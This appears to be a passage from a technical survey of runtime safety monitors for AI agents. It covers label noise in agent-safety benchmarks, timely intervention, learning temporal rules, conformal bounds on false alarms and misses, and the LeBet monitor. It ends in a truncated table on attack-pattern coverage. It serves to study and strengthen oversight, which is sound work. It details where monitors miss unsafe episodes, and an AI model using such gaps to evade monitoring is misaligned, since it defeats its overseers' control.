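For ATBench, two reviewers checked each of the 1,000 episodes and its proposed label, and a third resolved disagreements. They changed only five of the safe/unsafe labels. That low count may overstate how much people agree, because the reviewers started from a proposed label, which people tend to accept, and all five reviewers belonged to the author team. Three other annotators later independently classified 50 episodes already labelled unsafe. This measured agreement on the kind of danger, but not on whether an episode was unsafe.

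Other papers compare people's judgments with those of language-model judges. *LPS-Bench* (2026) covers agents that operate computers, and *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) covers agents that create and reuse their own tools. *Chain of Risk* (2026) examines models' reasoning and final responses, so its figures are only indirect evidence about agent episodes.

| Source | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
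| Li and colleagues | Three annotators against the final labels, 50 unsafe episodes | 84.7% on the source of risk, 67.3% on the type of failure, 84.7% on the harm |
| *LPS-Bench* | A language model against the consensus of two annotators | 96.19% (202 episodes matched) |
| *Your Agent May Misevolve* | A language model against human judges, 25 cases for each of two agents | Cohen's kappa of 0.72 and 0.82 |
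| *Chain of Risk* | Three people and two language models, 80 samples | 80.9% between people, 84.7% between people and models (reasoning traces) |

Cohen's kappa, (p − q)/(1 − q), corrects the observed agreement p for the agreement q expected by chance. The correction matters when unsafe episodes are rare. If two reviewers each marked a random 1% of episodes unsafe, they would agree on about 98% of all episodes, but their kappa would be about zero.

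The 96.19% figure is the highest, probably because the annotators had a written safety criterion for each case and the comparison uses their consensus, which leaves out their initial disagreements. The results in *Chain of Risk* are consistent with models labelling more steadily than people, but labellers who agree can all be making the same error. Many of the annotators in these studies are researchers or students in AI safety. A company's lawyers, developers and customers would probably disagree more.

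### Labels for episodes and for steps

*AgentDoG* calls an episode unsafe if at least one of its steps is unsafe. This works only if reviewers judge each step in context, since the send in "r s" is a leak only because of the read before it.

ATBench has no step labels, so it can't show whether an alarm came in time. Gu and colleagues add this information by marking three points in each unsafe episode:

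- the *signal*, the first step at which the risk is visible;
- the *boundary*, the step that violates the policy;
- the *last preventable step*, after which it is too late to prevent the harm.

Intervention is useful from the signal up to and including the last preventable step. In the following example, the monitor judges each action before the agent carries it out.

| Proposed action | Landmark | Best response |
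|---|---|---|
| Read the customer list | none | continue |
| Draft an e-mail offering the list to an outsider | signal | ask the user |
| Upload the list to a public link | boundary | stop |
| E-mail the link to the outsider | last preventable step | stop |

In StepSafe's training, asking at the signal earns 1 point, stopping earns 0.5 and continuing loses 1. At the last preventable step, stopping earns 1 point, while asking or continuing loses 1. If the read in the office agent's "r s" was an ordinary part of the task, all three landmarks fall on the send, so the monitor has only one useful moment to act.

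The window greatly affects some results. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3Guard, a filter for harmful text, flagged 43.7% of unsafe episodes, but only 24.4% in time. Its miss rate is therefore 75.6%, compared with 56.3% if judged by episode labels alone. The smaller version of StepSafe first intervened at the last preventable step or one step earlier in 59.1% of unsafe episodes. It intervened earlier still in 19.5% and missed the window in 21.3%. It also intervened in 20% of safe episodes.

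These timing figures depend on landmarks that a language model proposed and another model checked. The first model was given the whole episode, so it may have marked some signals that are recognisable only in light of later steps. The second was given only the prefix, which should catch some of these cases. Gu and colleagues also found that timely recall was within 2.3 percentage points of ordinary recall for 12 of 14 monitors. This suggests that the last preventable steps are not systematically too early, but people might still place the landmarks elsewhere.

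### What wrong labels do to measured recall

Suppose a share c of the "unsafe" labels in a test set is mistaken. If R is the monitor's true recall and F is the share of the mislabelled safe episodes on which it fires, then

measured recall = (1 − c)R + cF.

This assumes that the correctly labelled unsafe episodes are typical of all unsafe episodes. The table shows the result for a monitor with a true recall of 95%.

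| Share of "unsafe" labels that are mistaken | Fires on 1% of the mislabelled episodes | Fires on 50% | Fires on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.6% | 90.5% | 95.5% |
| 30% | 66.8% | 81.5% | 96.5% |
| 50% | 48.0% | 72.5% | 97.5% |

Mistaken labels can therefore make a monitor look much worse than it is, or slightly better. The case in the last column is a danger for learned monitors. If the same language model labels both the training and the test episodes, the monitor may learn the model's mistakes, and the test labels may then count those mistakes as correct.

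The share c can be high even when reviewers rarely make mistakes, because so few episodes are unsafe. If 100 of a million episodes are unsafe, and reviewers recognise 90 of these but wrongly flag one safe episode in 1,000, they produce about 1,090 "unsafe" labels, of which 92% are mistaken. A monitor with a true recall of 95% would then have a measured recall of about 9% if it fired on 1% of the mislabelled episodes, and 99.6% if it fired on all of them. A second review of every episode marked "unsafe" would remove most of this error, and in this example would mean rereading only about 1,090 episodes.

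Labelling unsafe episodes as safe inflates the measured false alarm rate. Suppose a monitor's true false alarm rate is 0.01%, and one in 10,000 episodes labelled safe is actually unsafe. If the monitor fires on 95% of those mislabelled episodes, its measured false alarm rate is almost 0.02%, nearly twice the true rate.

### Learning a formula when some labels are wrong

Neider and Gavran's method requires a formula to match every label, so one wrong label can force it to find a larger formula that makes an exception for that episode.

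Gaglione and colleagues relax this requirement with MaxSAT, a version of the SAT problem in which the solver must satisfy every hard constraint and maximize the number, or total weight, of the soft constraints it satisfies. The rules about a formula's structure and meaning stay hard, while each label becomes a soft constraint. The user chooses a tolerance κ, and the program looks for the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a fraction κ of the traces.

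For the office agent, κ = 0.2 allows one error in five episodes. The smallest formula that qualifies is X s, which means "the second event is a send". It has size two and misclassifies only "r r s", a real leak that the reviewers had labelled correctly. The solver has no way to identify the wrong label, so it misclassifies whichever episode allows the smallest formula. With κ = 0.4, a monitor that never fires would be acceptable, since only two of the five episodes are unsafe. In a log where one episode in 10,000 is unsafe, even a tolerance of 0.01% would allow such a monitor, unless the user gives unsafe labels more weight.

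Gaglione and colleagues tested the method on 148 samples generated from 12 known formulas, and on copies of these samples with 5% of the labels flipped. The time limit was 900 seconds. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* gives the results for three tolerances.

| κ | Unfinished, correct labels | Average formula size | Unfinished, 5% flipped | Average formula size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
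| 0.001 | 47 | 3.47 | 130 | 4.89 |
| 0.05 | 27 | 2.86 | 87 | 2.95 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 2.59 | 40 | 2.54 |

A higher tolerance makes the search much more practical when labels are wrong. It also gives smaller formulas when every label is correct, so the learner was probably discarding correct labels in some samples to get a formula with one fewer operator.

Tolerating some misclassified traces can also lead the program to accept a formula that is too simple. In a test with a robot that pushes objects, the program had to separate one strategy from the others in 300 traces. An STL formula of size two misclassified 19.33% of them and took 37 seconds to find. One of size three misclassified 15.67% and took 38 minutes. The 11 additional traces that the larger formula classified correctly were evidently not labelling errors, but with a tolerance of 20% the program would have accepted the smaller formula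 and treated them as errors.

A trace can be wrong even when its label is right. For example, a manager may approve a send by phone, so the log contains "r z s" instead of "r a s". *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) addresses this by considering every version of a trace that differs from the recorded one in at most k truth values. The formula has to match the label on at least one version, and the user can also allow a share of traces to fail this test. If z means that none of r, a and s occurred, changing one value turns "r z s" into "r a s", and a "safe" label no longer contradicts the intended rule.

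The number of versions grows quickly. The three-event trace has ten versions for k = 1, but a trace of 300 events with 20 predicates has 6,001 for k = 1 and about 18 million for k = 2. Allowing records to be reinterpreted also means that a real leak can be excused as an action that was approved but whose approval was not recorded.

In ten tests with known formulas, Fahim and colleagues' method never returned the original formula, though it often came closer than the MaxSAT learner. They call these results preliminary. In one test, the original rule was that an event never happens, but the learned rule was only that it doesn't happen at the first step. A monitor based on the learned rule would miss every later violation.

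### When both reviewers are right by their own policy

All of these methods assume that each episode has a correct label, which reviewers sometimes get wrong. This is reasonable when a tired reviewer overlooks an approval, but it fails for "a r s", where reviewers correctly apply different policies.

Suppose a log contains ten copies of "a r s", which reviewers label unsafe six times and safe four times. A MaxSAT learner choosing between the two rival formulas picks F(r ∧ (¬a U s)) and treats the four "safe" labels as noise. If the proportions were reversed, it would pick the other formula. Collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of how reviewers are split.

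Developers can distinguish random errors from principled disagreements by showing reviewers some of the same episodes again a few weeks later. Labels that were random errors will tend to change, while principled disagreements will stay the same and cluster in episodes that the reviewers can describe, such as those where approval came before the read. Developers can then handle the disagreement in three main ways.

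*Majority vote* works well when reviewers make random errors. If reviewers are independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five 0.9%. When reviewers disagree about policy, the result depends on who is on the panel. If 60% of potential reviewers want approval after the read and 40% accept approval before it, a random panel of three will call "a r s" unsafe 65% of the time. A very large panel would nearly always call it unsafe, but that only shows which policy is more popular.

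*Abstention* leaves disputed cases undecided. Gu and colleagues set aside steps for which they cannot defend a label, and *AgentDoG* sends episodes to people when its models disagree. This keeps bad labels out of training, but it also removes hard cases from the test. If 80% of episodes are undisputed and a monitor is right on 95% of those, its accuracy on all episodes could be from 76% to 96%, depending on how the disputes are resolved. Developers should report how many episodes they excluded.

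*One monitor per stated policy* keeps the disagreement visible. Developers write down each policy, label the disputed episodes once under each, and learn a separate formula from each set of labels. They use the undisputed episodes to train every monitor, so the few unsafe examples aren't split between monitors. Each error rate then refers to a definite policy, and the organisation has to choose which policy applies. But ten independent yes/no disputes would produce 1,024 possible policies, so this is practical only for a few important disputes.

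The last two approaches also work together while the agent runs. If all the monitors fire, the system blocks the action, and if they disagree, it asks the user. On "a r s", the agent would have to ask for approval again before sending. If the user approves, the episode becomes "a r a s", which is safe under all three policies. The disagreement then adds only one question, though a user who gets too many such questions may stop reading them.

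## Statistical bounds on false alarms and misses

*Conformal calibration* gives a guaranteed upper bound on one of a monitor's error rates on new episodes. It starts with a monitor that assigns each prefix a risk score, and uses held-out labelled episodes to set the score at which the monitor raises an alarm.

A formula such as F(r ∧ (¬a U s)) has no threshold to set, because it either fires or doesn't. But many readable monitors also produce a number that can serve as the score, such as the robustness of an STL formula, the risk that a Markov chain predicts, or the share of steps on which a rule has fired.

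### Setting a threshold by ranks

An episode's score is the highest score of any of its prefixes, so the monitor fires on an episode exactly when its score exceeds the threshold.

Suppose four held-out safe episodes score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. If safe episodes are exchangeable, a fifth is equally likely to take any of the five places in the ranking. It has at most a one in five chance of scoring above 0.7, so an alarm threshold of 0.7 keeps the false alarm rate at or below 20%.

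With N calibration episodes, let s₍ₖ₎ be the k-th smallest score. The same argument gives

Pr(new score ≤ s₍ₖ₎) ≥ k/(N + 1),

with equality if no two scores are the same. To keep the error rate at or below e, the developer sets the threshold at s₍ₖ₎, where k is (N + 1)(1 − e) rounded up. If k comes out larger than N, there is no such score, and the only monitor sure to meet the bound is one that never fires. Avoiding this requires (N + 1)(1 − e) ≤ N, which simplifies to

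N ≥ 1/e − 1.

The derivation uses only safe episodes, so the result does not limit misses. For example, a monitor that gives every episode a random score could be calibrated in the same way. With its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it would miss about 95% of unsafe episodes.

The same procedure bounds the miss rate when applied to unsafe episodes, with a threshold low enough that nearly all of them exceed it. Their scores should include only prefixes up to the last preventable step. The table shows the minimum number of calibration episodes, and how many ordinary episodes are needed to find that many unsafe ones if one in 10,000 is unsafe.

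| Error level e | Calibration episodes needed | Ordinary episodes, if they must be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 40,000 |
| 10% | 9 | 90,000 |
| 5% | 19 | 190,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 990,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 10 million |

Bounding the false-alarm rate at even 0.1% is feasible, but bounding the miss rate at 1% takes about a million ordinary episodes. Many runs from one incident don't help, because a bound calibrated on the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would apply to another agent in that attack, but not to a new attack.

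### Robot monitors calibrated on successful runs

Several recent robot monitors bound only false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which monitors robots that learned tasks such as sorting blocks or folding a rope from human demonstrations. FIPER scores how unfamiliar the camera images are and how uncertain the robot's planned actions are, and it raises an alarm when both scores exceed their thresholds.

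Römer and colleagues calibrate these FIPER thresholds on successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. This guarantees that FIPER flags a new successful run with probability at most δ. They write that a matching guarantee for failures would require failure data, which they chose not to assume they would have because causing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings.

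The number of runs also limits how small δ can be. The experiments averaged results over ten levels from 1% to 10%. With ten runs, the rank formula allows no level below 1/11, or 9.1%, so nine of the ten levels could not be achieved on the real tasks.

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) monitor robots that follow plain-language instructions. They train a neural network to score each step, using runs labelled only as successes or failures. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one, so nobody has to mark when things went wrong. They then use only successful runs to calibrate a threshold that varies over time. This again bounds only the share of successful runs with a false alarm.

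The tests produced many failures, with one of the robot models succeeding in just 51% of its runs. Park and colleagues could have set aside some failed runs and used them to bound the miss rate too, at least for failures of the kinds they had recorded.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) also develops robot monitors that need no failure data. This makes them much easier to build, but users still need failed runs to find out how many failures the monitors miss.

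### A flight-test monitor calibrated on unsafe runs

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, bound misses because they can simulate as many unsafe runs as they need. Test pilots fly risky manoeuvres in aircraft whose characteristics are still uncertain. The simulator draws these characteristics at random from a known range, then applies the rudder for one second in each direction. A run is unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. The simulator keeps generating runs until 50 are unsafe.

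The monitor must warn the pilot 0.25 seconds before the limit is reached. It works as follows:

1. A linear model predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from the last three measurements.
2. The monitor compares this prediction with stored predictions from safe and unsafe runs. Its score is the squared distance to the nearest unsafe one minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger.
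3. For calibration, the program computes this score for each unsafe run at the moment 0.25 seconds before the violation. It leaves out the run itself when it looks for the nearest unsafe neighbour.
4. It ranks the 50 scores. For a miss rate of at most 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest, because 51 × 0.9 = 45.9. The monitor fires at or below this value.

With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%. Feldman and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten data sets and tested each monitor on 500 runs. On average, the monitors missed no more unsafe runs than the chosen level allowed.

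This design does not bound the false alarm rate. A monitor that always fires never misses anything, so a bound on misses alone is as easy to meet as a bound on false alarms alone. In the tests, most alternatives raised more false alarms than the nearest-neighbour monitor at the same target. The exception was a simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration, which can be used only when someone has already written down the safety limit. The guarantee on misses assumes that the real aircraft is a typical draw from the simulator's range.

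### Errors per step and errors per episode

A low error rate per step can add up to a high one per episode, as with auto mode's blocked tool calls. If a monitor has a false alarm probability of α at each of K steps, its false alarm rate per episode can be anywhere from α, when the false alarms at every step fall in the same episodes, to Kα, when no two fall in the same episode.

One of the three versions of FIPER's threshold takes a separate quantile of the calibration scores at each time step, so the guarantee for whole runs does not apply to it. The three versions gave these results, averaged over the five tasks.

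| Threshold | Guarantee covers whole runs | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band that varies over time | yes | 16% | 28% |
| Constant | yes | 13% | 41% |
| Separate quantile at each step | no | 35% | 9% |

Römer and colleagues chose between the versions using a measure that rewards early detection. The version without the guarantee scored best, so the paper's main results come from it. Even the two guaranteed versions exceeded the average target of 5.5%. A likely reason is that many test runs used altered objects or positions that were absent from the calibration runs. Römer and colleagues also used the same runs for training and calibration, which the proof does not allow.

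*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies how to combine guarantees from separate steps. The usual method is the *Bonferroni correction*, which allows each of K steps an error rate of α/K. The total error rate is then at most α, however the errors depend on one another. Long episodes require a lot of calibration data under this method. For example, a 5% bound over 300 steps allows each step an error rate of 0.017%, which would take 5,999 calibration episodes.

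It is tempting to reduce this cost by subtracting the overlap between errors. For two steps, this is exact:

Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A and B).

For three or more steps, subtracting every pairwise overlap can underestimate the failure rate. If three steps each fail 10% of the time and always together, the true rate of at least one failure is 10%, but the formula gives 30% − 30% = 0. Li proves that it is safe to subtract only the overlaps along a tree that connects the steps. In this example, the tree has two links, so the result is 30% − 20% = 10%.

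In a pipeline that first classified network traffic and then identified the type of attack, the Bonferroni method covered both answers in 92.7% of cases on average, above its 90% target. Using the overlap tightened the bound by 13.7% when an auditor could observe both steps together on enough cases, but by only 0.6% when they had to combine separate certificates.

A monitor that watches one agent can usually avoid the problem by calibrating on the highest score in each episode. Each episode then supplies one number, and the rank argument covers all the steps in that episode at once.

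Misses combine differently, because one timely alarm is enough to catch an episode. A monitor that detects each of ten warning signs with 20% probability would miss 11% of such episodes if its errors were independent. If the only warning sign is the harmful act itself, it would miss 80%. A miss rate per step is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many chances the monitor gets.

### Average guarantees and guarantees for one monitor

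The rank argument gives an error rate averaged over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. An operator has only one monitor, calibrated on one set, and its true error rate can be higher than that average.

Suppose a developer wants a miss rate of at most 5% and sets the threshold at the lowest score among 19 independent unsafe episodes. The true miss rate exceeds m only if none of the 19 fell among the lowest-scoring share m of unsafe episodes. This has probability (1 − m)¹⁹, which is 38% for m = 5% and 14% for m = 10%. So more than a third of developers who follow this procedure would deploy a monitor that misses more than 5% of unsafe episodes, although the average miss rate across all of them is exactly 5%.

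A *training-conditional* guarantee limits how often this happens. By the formula for a test without misses, the developer needs 59 unsafe episodes instead of 19 to be 95% confident that this particular monitor has a miss rate of at most 5%. For a miss rate of at most 1%, the developer needs 299 instead of 99.

These calculations assume that the score was fixed before calibration, but the flight-test monitor uses its 50 unsafe runs both to compute scores and to set the threshold. The average guarantee still holds, but a training-conditional guarantee generally requires further assumptions. It would be useful to know which assumptions are enough, because reusing data is attractive when unsafe episodes are scarce.

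### How LeBet learns a rule set

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, address this question for readable rules. Their method, LeBet, learns an OR of ANDs and uses the same episodes for learning and calibration. A label of 1 means the run needed an intervention, and 0 means the agent could have continued without one.

The threshold must be high enough to limit false alarms on safe episodes and low enough to limit misses on unsafe ones. If the lowest threshold that meets the false-alarm bound is above the highest that meets the miss bound, no threshold meets both, and the monitor needs a better score. LeBet uses the distance between these two thresholds as its learning objective.

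LeBet tracks the share of steps so far on which the rule set has fired. If it has fired on 30 of the first 50 steps, the share is 0.6. From step 50 to step 500, LeBet records the highest share in each successful run and the lowest in each failed run. It then looks for a rule set for which these shares are low in successful runs and high in failed runs, with a large gap between them.

In the experiment, Chen and colleagues set the objective to allow 10% of successful runs to exceed the lower level and 60% of failed runs to fall short of the upper one, which leaves room for many misses. Three of the 34 successful training runs could therefore exceed the lower level, so it was the 31st smallest value when each run's highest share was ranked. For the 146 failed runs, the upper level was the 88th smallest of their lowest shares. The best rule set found had levels of 0.68 and 0.88, a gap of 0.20.

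Checking every rule set is impossible. The pool had 5,356 predicates, which form more than 14 million pairs, and a rule set could have up to eight rules with up to eight predicates each. LeBet therefore uses a local search:

1. It starts with a random set of one-predicate rules.
2. It picks a successful run on which the rules fire too often, or a failed run on which they fire too seldom, and a step that contributes to the problem.
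3. To reduce firing, it adds a predicate to a rule that fired at that step, or deletes the rule. To increase firing, it adds a new one-predicate rule that is true there, or removes a predicate from an existing rule.
4. It deletes any redundant rule. If "tool error" is already a rule, "tool error and repeated action" adds nothing.
5. It measures the gap for each candidate on all the training runs and usually moves to the best one. A quarter of the time, it moves to a random candidate, which helps it leave dead ends.

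Each edit to a rule changes how often the monitor fires in a predictable direction. Adding a predicate, for example, can only make it fire less often, on both successes and failures, so the program has to check whether the gap grew. Chen and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds from each of 20 random starts and kept the rule set with the largest gap, breaking ties in favor of the set with fewer predicates.

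### The betting statistic

LeBet does not intervene when a rule first fires. It accumulates evidence, which starts at 1 and is multiplied after each step by

exp(λX) / (1 − p + p·exp(λ)),

where X is 1 if the rule set fires and 0 if it doesn't. The reference p is the midpoint of the two levels, 0.78. The stake λ controls how strongly each step counts, and its value here is 0.32764. LeBet intervenes if the evidence reaches 1/α between steps 50 and 500. With α = 0.01, the target is 100.

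With these values, a firing multiplies the evidence by 1.0655 and a silent step multiplies it by 0.7678. If the rules fired with a probability of exactly 0.78 at every step, whatever had happened before, the average multiplier would be

0.78 × 1.0655 + 0.22 × 0.7678 = 1.

The evidence then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however long the game lasts, because otherwise the average holding would exceed 1. If the firing probability is lower, so is the chance. LeBet can therefore check the evidence after every step without a Bonferroni correction.

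The multipliers also determine how long an intervention takes. With a firing at every step, the evidence grows by a factor of 1.0655 each time and passes 100 at step 73, since ln 100 / ln 1.0655 = 4.605/0.0634 = 72.6. A step without a firing cancels about four firings.

| Share of steps on which the rules fire | Steps until the evidence reaches 100 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 73 |
| 95% | about 98 |
| 90% | about 150 |
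| 85% | about 322 |
| 80% | never |

This monitor would not work for the office agent. A single irreversible act, such as sending out a secret, would raise the evidence by less than 7%, and a run that ends before step 50 can never trigger an intervention. A larger stake would not help, because each step where the rule does not fire would then reduce the evidence faster. The method suits failures that build up over many steps. To stop a leak, a monitor has to act the first time its rule fires, so the rule must almost never fire at any point in a safe episode.

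### The SWE-bench Lite test

Chen and colleagues tested LeBet with a coding agent based on the language model Ministral 3 8B. The tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 real software issues. They trained on 180 randomly chosen runs and evaluated on the other 120.

| Evaluation runs | Stopped | Allowed to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 29 | 69 |
| Successful | 3 | 19 |

LeBet stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed (29.6%) and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded (13.6%), and cut the agent's token use by 34.46%. Among the runs it allowed to finish, 21.6% succeeded, compared with 18.3% without a monitor. With LeBet, the agent solves three fewer tasks in total but about 32% more per token, a tradeoff that someone paying for thousands of such runs might accept.

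The result is much less informative about safety, because the labels record task failure rather than harm. A monitor that missed 70% of unsafe episodes would also be far less useful than one that misses 70% of wasted episodes.

The false alarm rate is very uncertain because the evaluation included only 22 successes. The monitor stopped three of them, and a standard 95% interval around that rate spans about 3% to 35%. The rate on the training runs was 1 in 34. The evaluation also does not clearly show that the monitor can tell failures from successes. The monitor stopped 32 of the 120 runs, and a random choice of 32 would include three or fewer successes 10% of the time. Of the runs it stopped, 91% were failures, compared with 82% of all runs.

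The learned rule set has seven rules and ten predicates. In plain language, it fires if any of these is true:

1. The last 50 steps include at least eight failed repeats of an earlier action.
2. The agent's messages signalled difficulty at eight steps in a row, ending eight steps ago.
3. The latest five steps include at least two failed repeats.
4. The five steps ending eight steps ago had more than two tool errors, or the run is too short to tell.
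5. Eight steps ago, the agent had made fewer than three edits.
6. Two steps ago, the agent had made fewer than 32 failed repeats, and its first 50 steps include fewer than two repeated actions.
7. The first 20 steps include at least two tool errors, while failed tests have been few, both recently and in the first 50 steps.

Rules 1 to 3 describe an agent that is stuck, but rule 4 fires on the first 12 steps of every run because its window isn't complete until step 13. Rule 6 fires when the agent does not repeat itself. If an agent repeats at most one action in its first 50 steps, rule 6 fires at every step up to 73, and LeBet then stops the run. Rule 5 has the same effect on an agent that makes fewer than three edits in its first 65 steps.

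For example, LeBet stopped one failed and one successful evaluation run at step 73 because the rules had fired at every step of both, making the evidence identical. In the failed run, the agent kept trying the same edit although the text it wanted to replace wasn't there. In the successful run, the agent had already corrected a default file permission and was looking through documentation.

The monitor therefore resembles a limit of 73 steps with some exceptions. That may still be a good policy, but Chen and colleagues compare it only with letting every run finish. A plain step limit would be the natural baseline because practitioners already use them. The example also supports using readable rules, because anyone who works through rule 6 can see that it needs an explanation.

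### Exchangeability and stability

Under two assumptions, LeBet's main theorem bounds the probability that the monitor stops the next successful run and the probability that it misses the next failed one. The bounds are training-conditional, meaning that both probabilities are conditioned on the developer's training runs.

The first assumption is that successful runs are exchangeable with one another, and that failed runs are too. This must also hold for an *extension*, a number of further runs that nobody needs to observe. The runs may depend on one another, but future runs must not differ systematically from past ones.

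The other assumption is *leave-one-out stability*. Suppose a developer swaps some training runs for others of the same class and learns the rules again, leaving out any training run used to test stability. The highest and lowest expected firing rates must then stay within a fixed margin for nearly all runs. The rules may change as long as they fire about equally often. A random search through thousands of overlapping predicates might not be this stable, and Chen and colleagues do not estimate the margin for their SWE-bench monitor. They verified the proofs with the proof checker Lean 4, which makes a mathematical error unlikely but doesn't show that the assumptions hold for a particular agent.

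Even under ideal conditions, 34 successful runs give a weak guarantee. Assume perfect stability and an unlimited extension. The paper's simplest formula for the main part of the false alarm bound then becomes

ε₀ + √((1 + ln(2/β)) / (2n₀)),

where ε₀ is the share of successful runs allowed to exceed the lower level, n₀ is the number of successful training runs, and 1 − β is the confidence. With ε₀ = 0.1, n₀ = 34 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.1 + 0.242, or about 34% at 90% confidence. An exact calculation with ranks, which the paper also provides, lowers this to about 25%. If the extension contains only one run, the theorem gives no useful bound at all.

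The theorem then adds a term for the betting. This term is at most α, here 1%, if an upper estimate of the firing rate in successful runs stays below the reference of 0.78. With these settings, the estimate includes an allowance of at least 0.115 for sampling error. If leaving out single runs keeps the lower level near 0.68, the estimate is at least 0.795, which is above the reference, and the betting term is roughly 10% or more.

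More data would tighten the bound slowly. Reducing the square-root term to 5% would take about 800 successful runs, and the bound would still be at least 15% because the objective allows 10%. If the 22 successful evaluation runs are independent, they give an upper bound of about 28% at 90% confidence without assuming stability.

### Calibrating a finished monitor

Chen and colleagues contrast LeBet with methods that take a monitor's output as given and turn it into online decisions with controlled error rates. They cite *E-valuator* (Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026), which uses sequential hypothesis testing, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer and colleagues, 2026), which uses calibrated thresholds. The main difference is that LeBet uses statistical requirements to choose the rules, while the other two methods apply them to an existing signal.

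If an existing signal separates safe from unsafe runs poorly, calibrating it can only trade false alarms against misses. LeBet has the advantage of optimizing directly for a signal that separates them, but its guarantee depends on stability, whereas the guarantee from calibration on fresh runs does not.

For the SWE-bench data, splitting the successful runs would have given a much stronger guarantee on false alarms than the theorem does. A developer could have learned the rules from 17 of the 34 successful runs and set the evidence threshold at the highest evidence in the other 17. The average false alarm rate would then be at most 1/18, or 5.6%. For that particular monitor, the upper bound would be about 13% at 90% confidence, assuming independent runs. However, rules learned from half the successes would probably be worse, and the higher threshold might catch fewer failures.

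## Unsafe behaviour that the training episodes do not contain

A calibrated threshold controls how often a monitor errs, but it can't make a rule match behaviour it doesn't describe. *Pattern coverage* is the share of unsafe behaviour, by probability, that a monitor's rules can match. Suppose 60% of the office agent's future leaks follow the pattern "r s", 25% follow "r r s", and 15% follow "r z s", which is missing from the training data. The rule F(r ∧ X s) requires the send to come directly after a read, so it matches only the first two patterns and has a pattern coverage of 85%. The intended rule, F(r ∧ (¬a U s)), matches all three.

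*Conformal coverage* is the probability that a new score falls on the expected side of a calibrated threshold. A monitor can have it without pattern coverage. Suppose an episode scores 1 if F(r ∧ X s) fires and 0 otherwise. Calibrating on safe episodes can bound the false alarm rate, but the monitor will still miss every "r z s". A developer could instead calibrate on unsafe episodes for a miss rate of at most 10%. However, a large calibration set would contain so many "r z s" episodes, which score 0, that the threshold would have to be low enough for a score of 0 to trigger the monitor. The monitor would then fire on every safe episode too.

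### Estimating the share of unseen patterns

A sample contains some information about what has not been observed. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, describe the problem of estimating the probability that, after n draws from an urn of coloured balls, the next ball will have a new colour. The *Good-Turing estimate* of this probability is the number of colours seen exactly once, divided by n.

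If n + 1 unsafe episodes are in random order, the last one shows a new pattern exactly when its pattern occurs only once among all n + 1. Each episode is equally likely to be last, so the probability of a new pattern is the expected number of patterns that occur once, divided by n + 1. The developer has only n episodes, so they estimate this probability by counting the patterns that occur once in those episodes and dividing by n. If 50 leaks include six patterns that occur once, the estimated probability that the next leak shows a new pattern is 6/50, or 12%.

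The Good-Turing estimate is slightly too high on average, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but its random error matters more. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, which for n = 50 leaks means a typical error of up to 11 percentage points. Lee and Böhme used a genetic algorithm to find estimators with about 80% of Good-Turing's squared error, but this reduces the typical error by only about a tenth.

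The difference between 0.1% and 1% of unseen leaks can matter for safety, and such small shares are the hardest to estimate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator gets the ratio of the estimated share to the true share right for every distribution, even with unlimited data. It also warns against assuming that the unseen share is zero.

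The estimate depends heavily on how a pattern is defined. If every distinct sequence is a pattern, the office agent's two unsafe episodes, "r s" and "r r s", are two patterns that each occur once, and the estimate is 100%. If the pattern is "a read directly followed by a send", both episodes contain the same pattern, and the estimate is zero. The sequence "r z s" would be new under both definitions.

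The estimate also assumes that episodes are independent. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face could all show one pattern, and the estimate would then be zero even though the episodes came from a single incident. A sufficiently general rule may also match a new pattern, so the monitor will not necessarily miss it.

### Zhang's bound on recall

Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, argues that the spread of attack patterns limits every monitor with a fixed set of temporal rules. A pattern is a trigger paired with a forbidden action. Each rule is supposed to fire when a forbidden action follows a trigger within a few steps, though the printed formula lacks the "not" that would forbid the action.

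Let p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … be the probabilities of the patterns, from the commonest to the rarest. Zhang's theorem is that a monitor with n rules has a recall of at most

C_n = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_n.

The proof has three steps:

1. Each rule detects one pattern, so n rules detect at most n patterns.
2. Each attack belongs to one pattern, so recall is the sum of the probabilities of the detected patterns.
3. No n patterns have a larger total probability than the n commonest.

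With the leak probabilities above, a monitor with two one-pattern rules could catch at most 85% of leaks.

Zhang then uses entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, to measure how widely the attacks are spread; it is low when a few patterns dominate. To test the theory, Zhang learned eight rules from 847 recorded attacks on GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents, and ran the same set of attacks against eight models.

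| Model | Entropy (bits) | Reported bound C₈ | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
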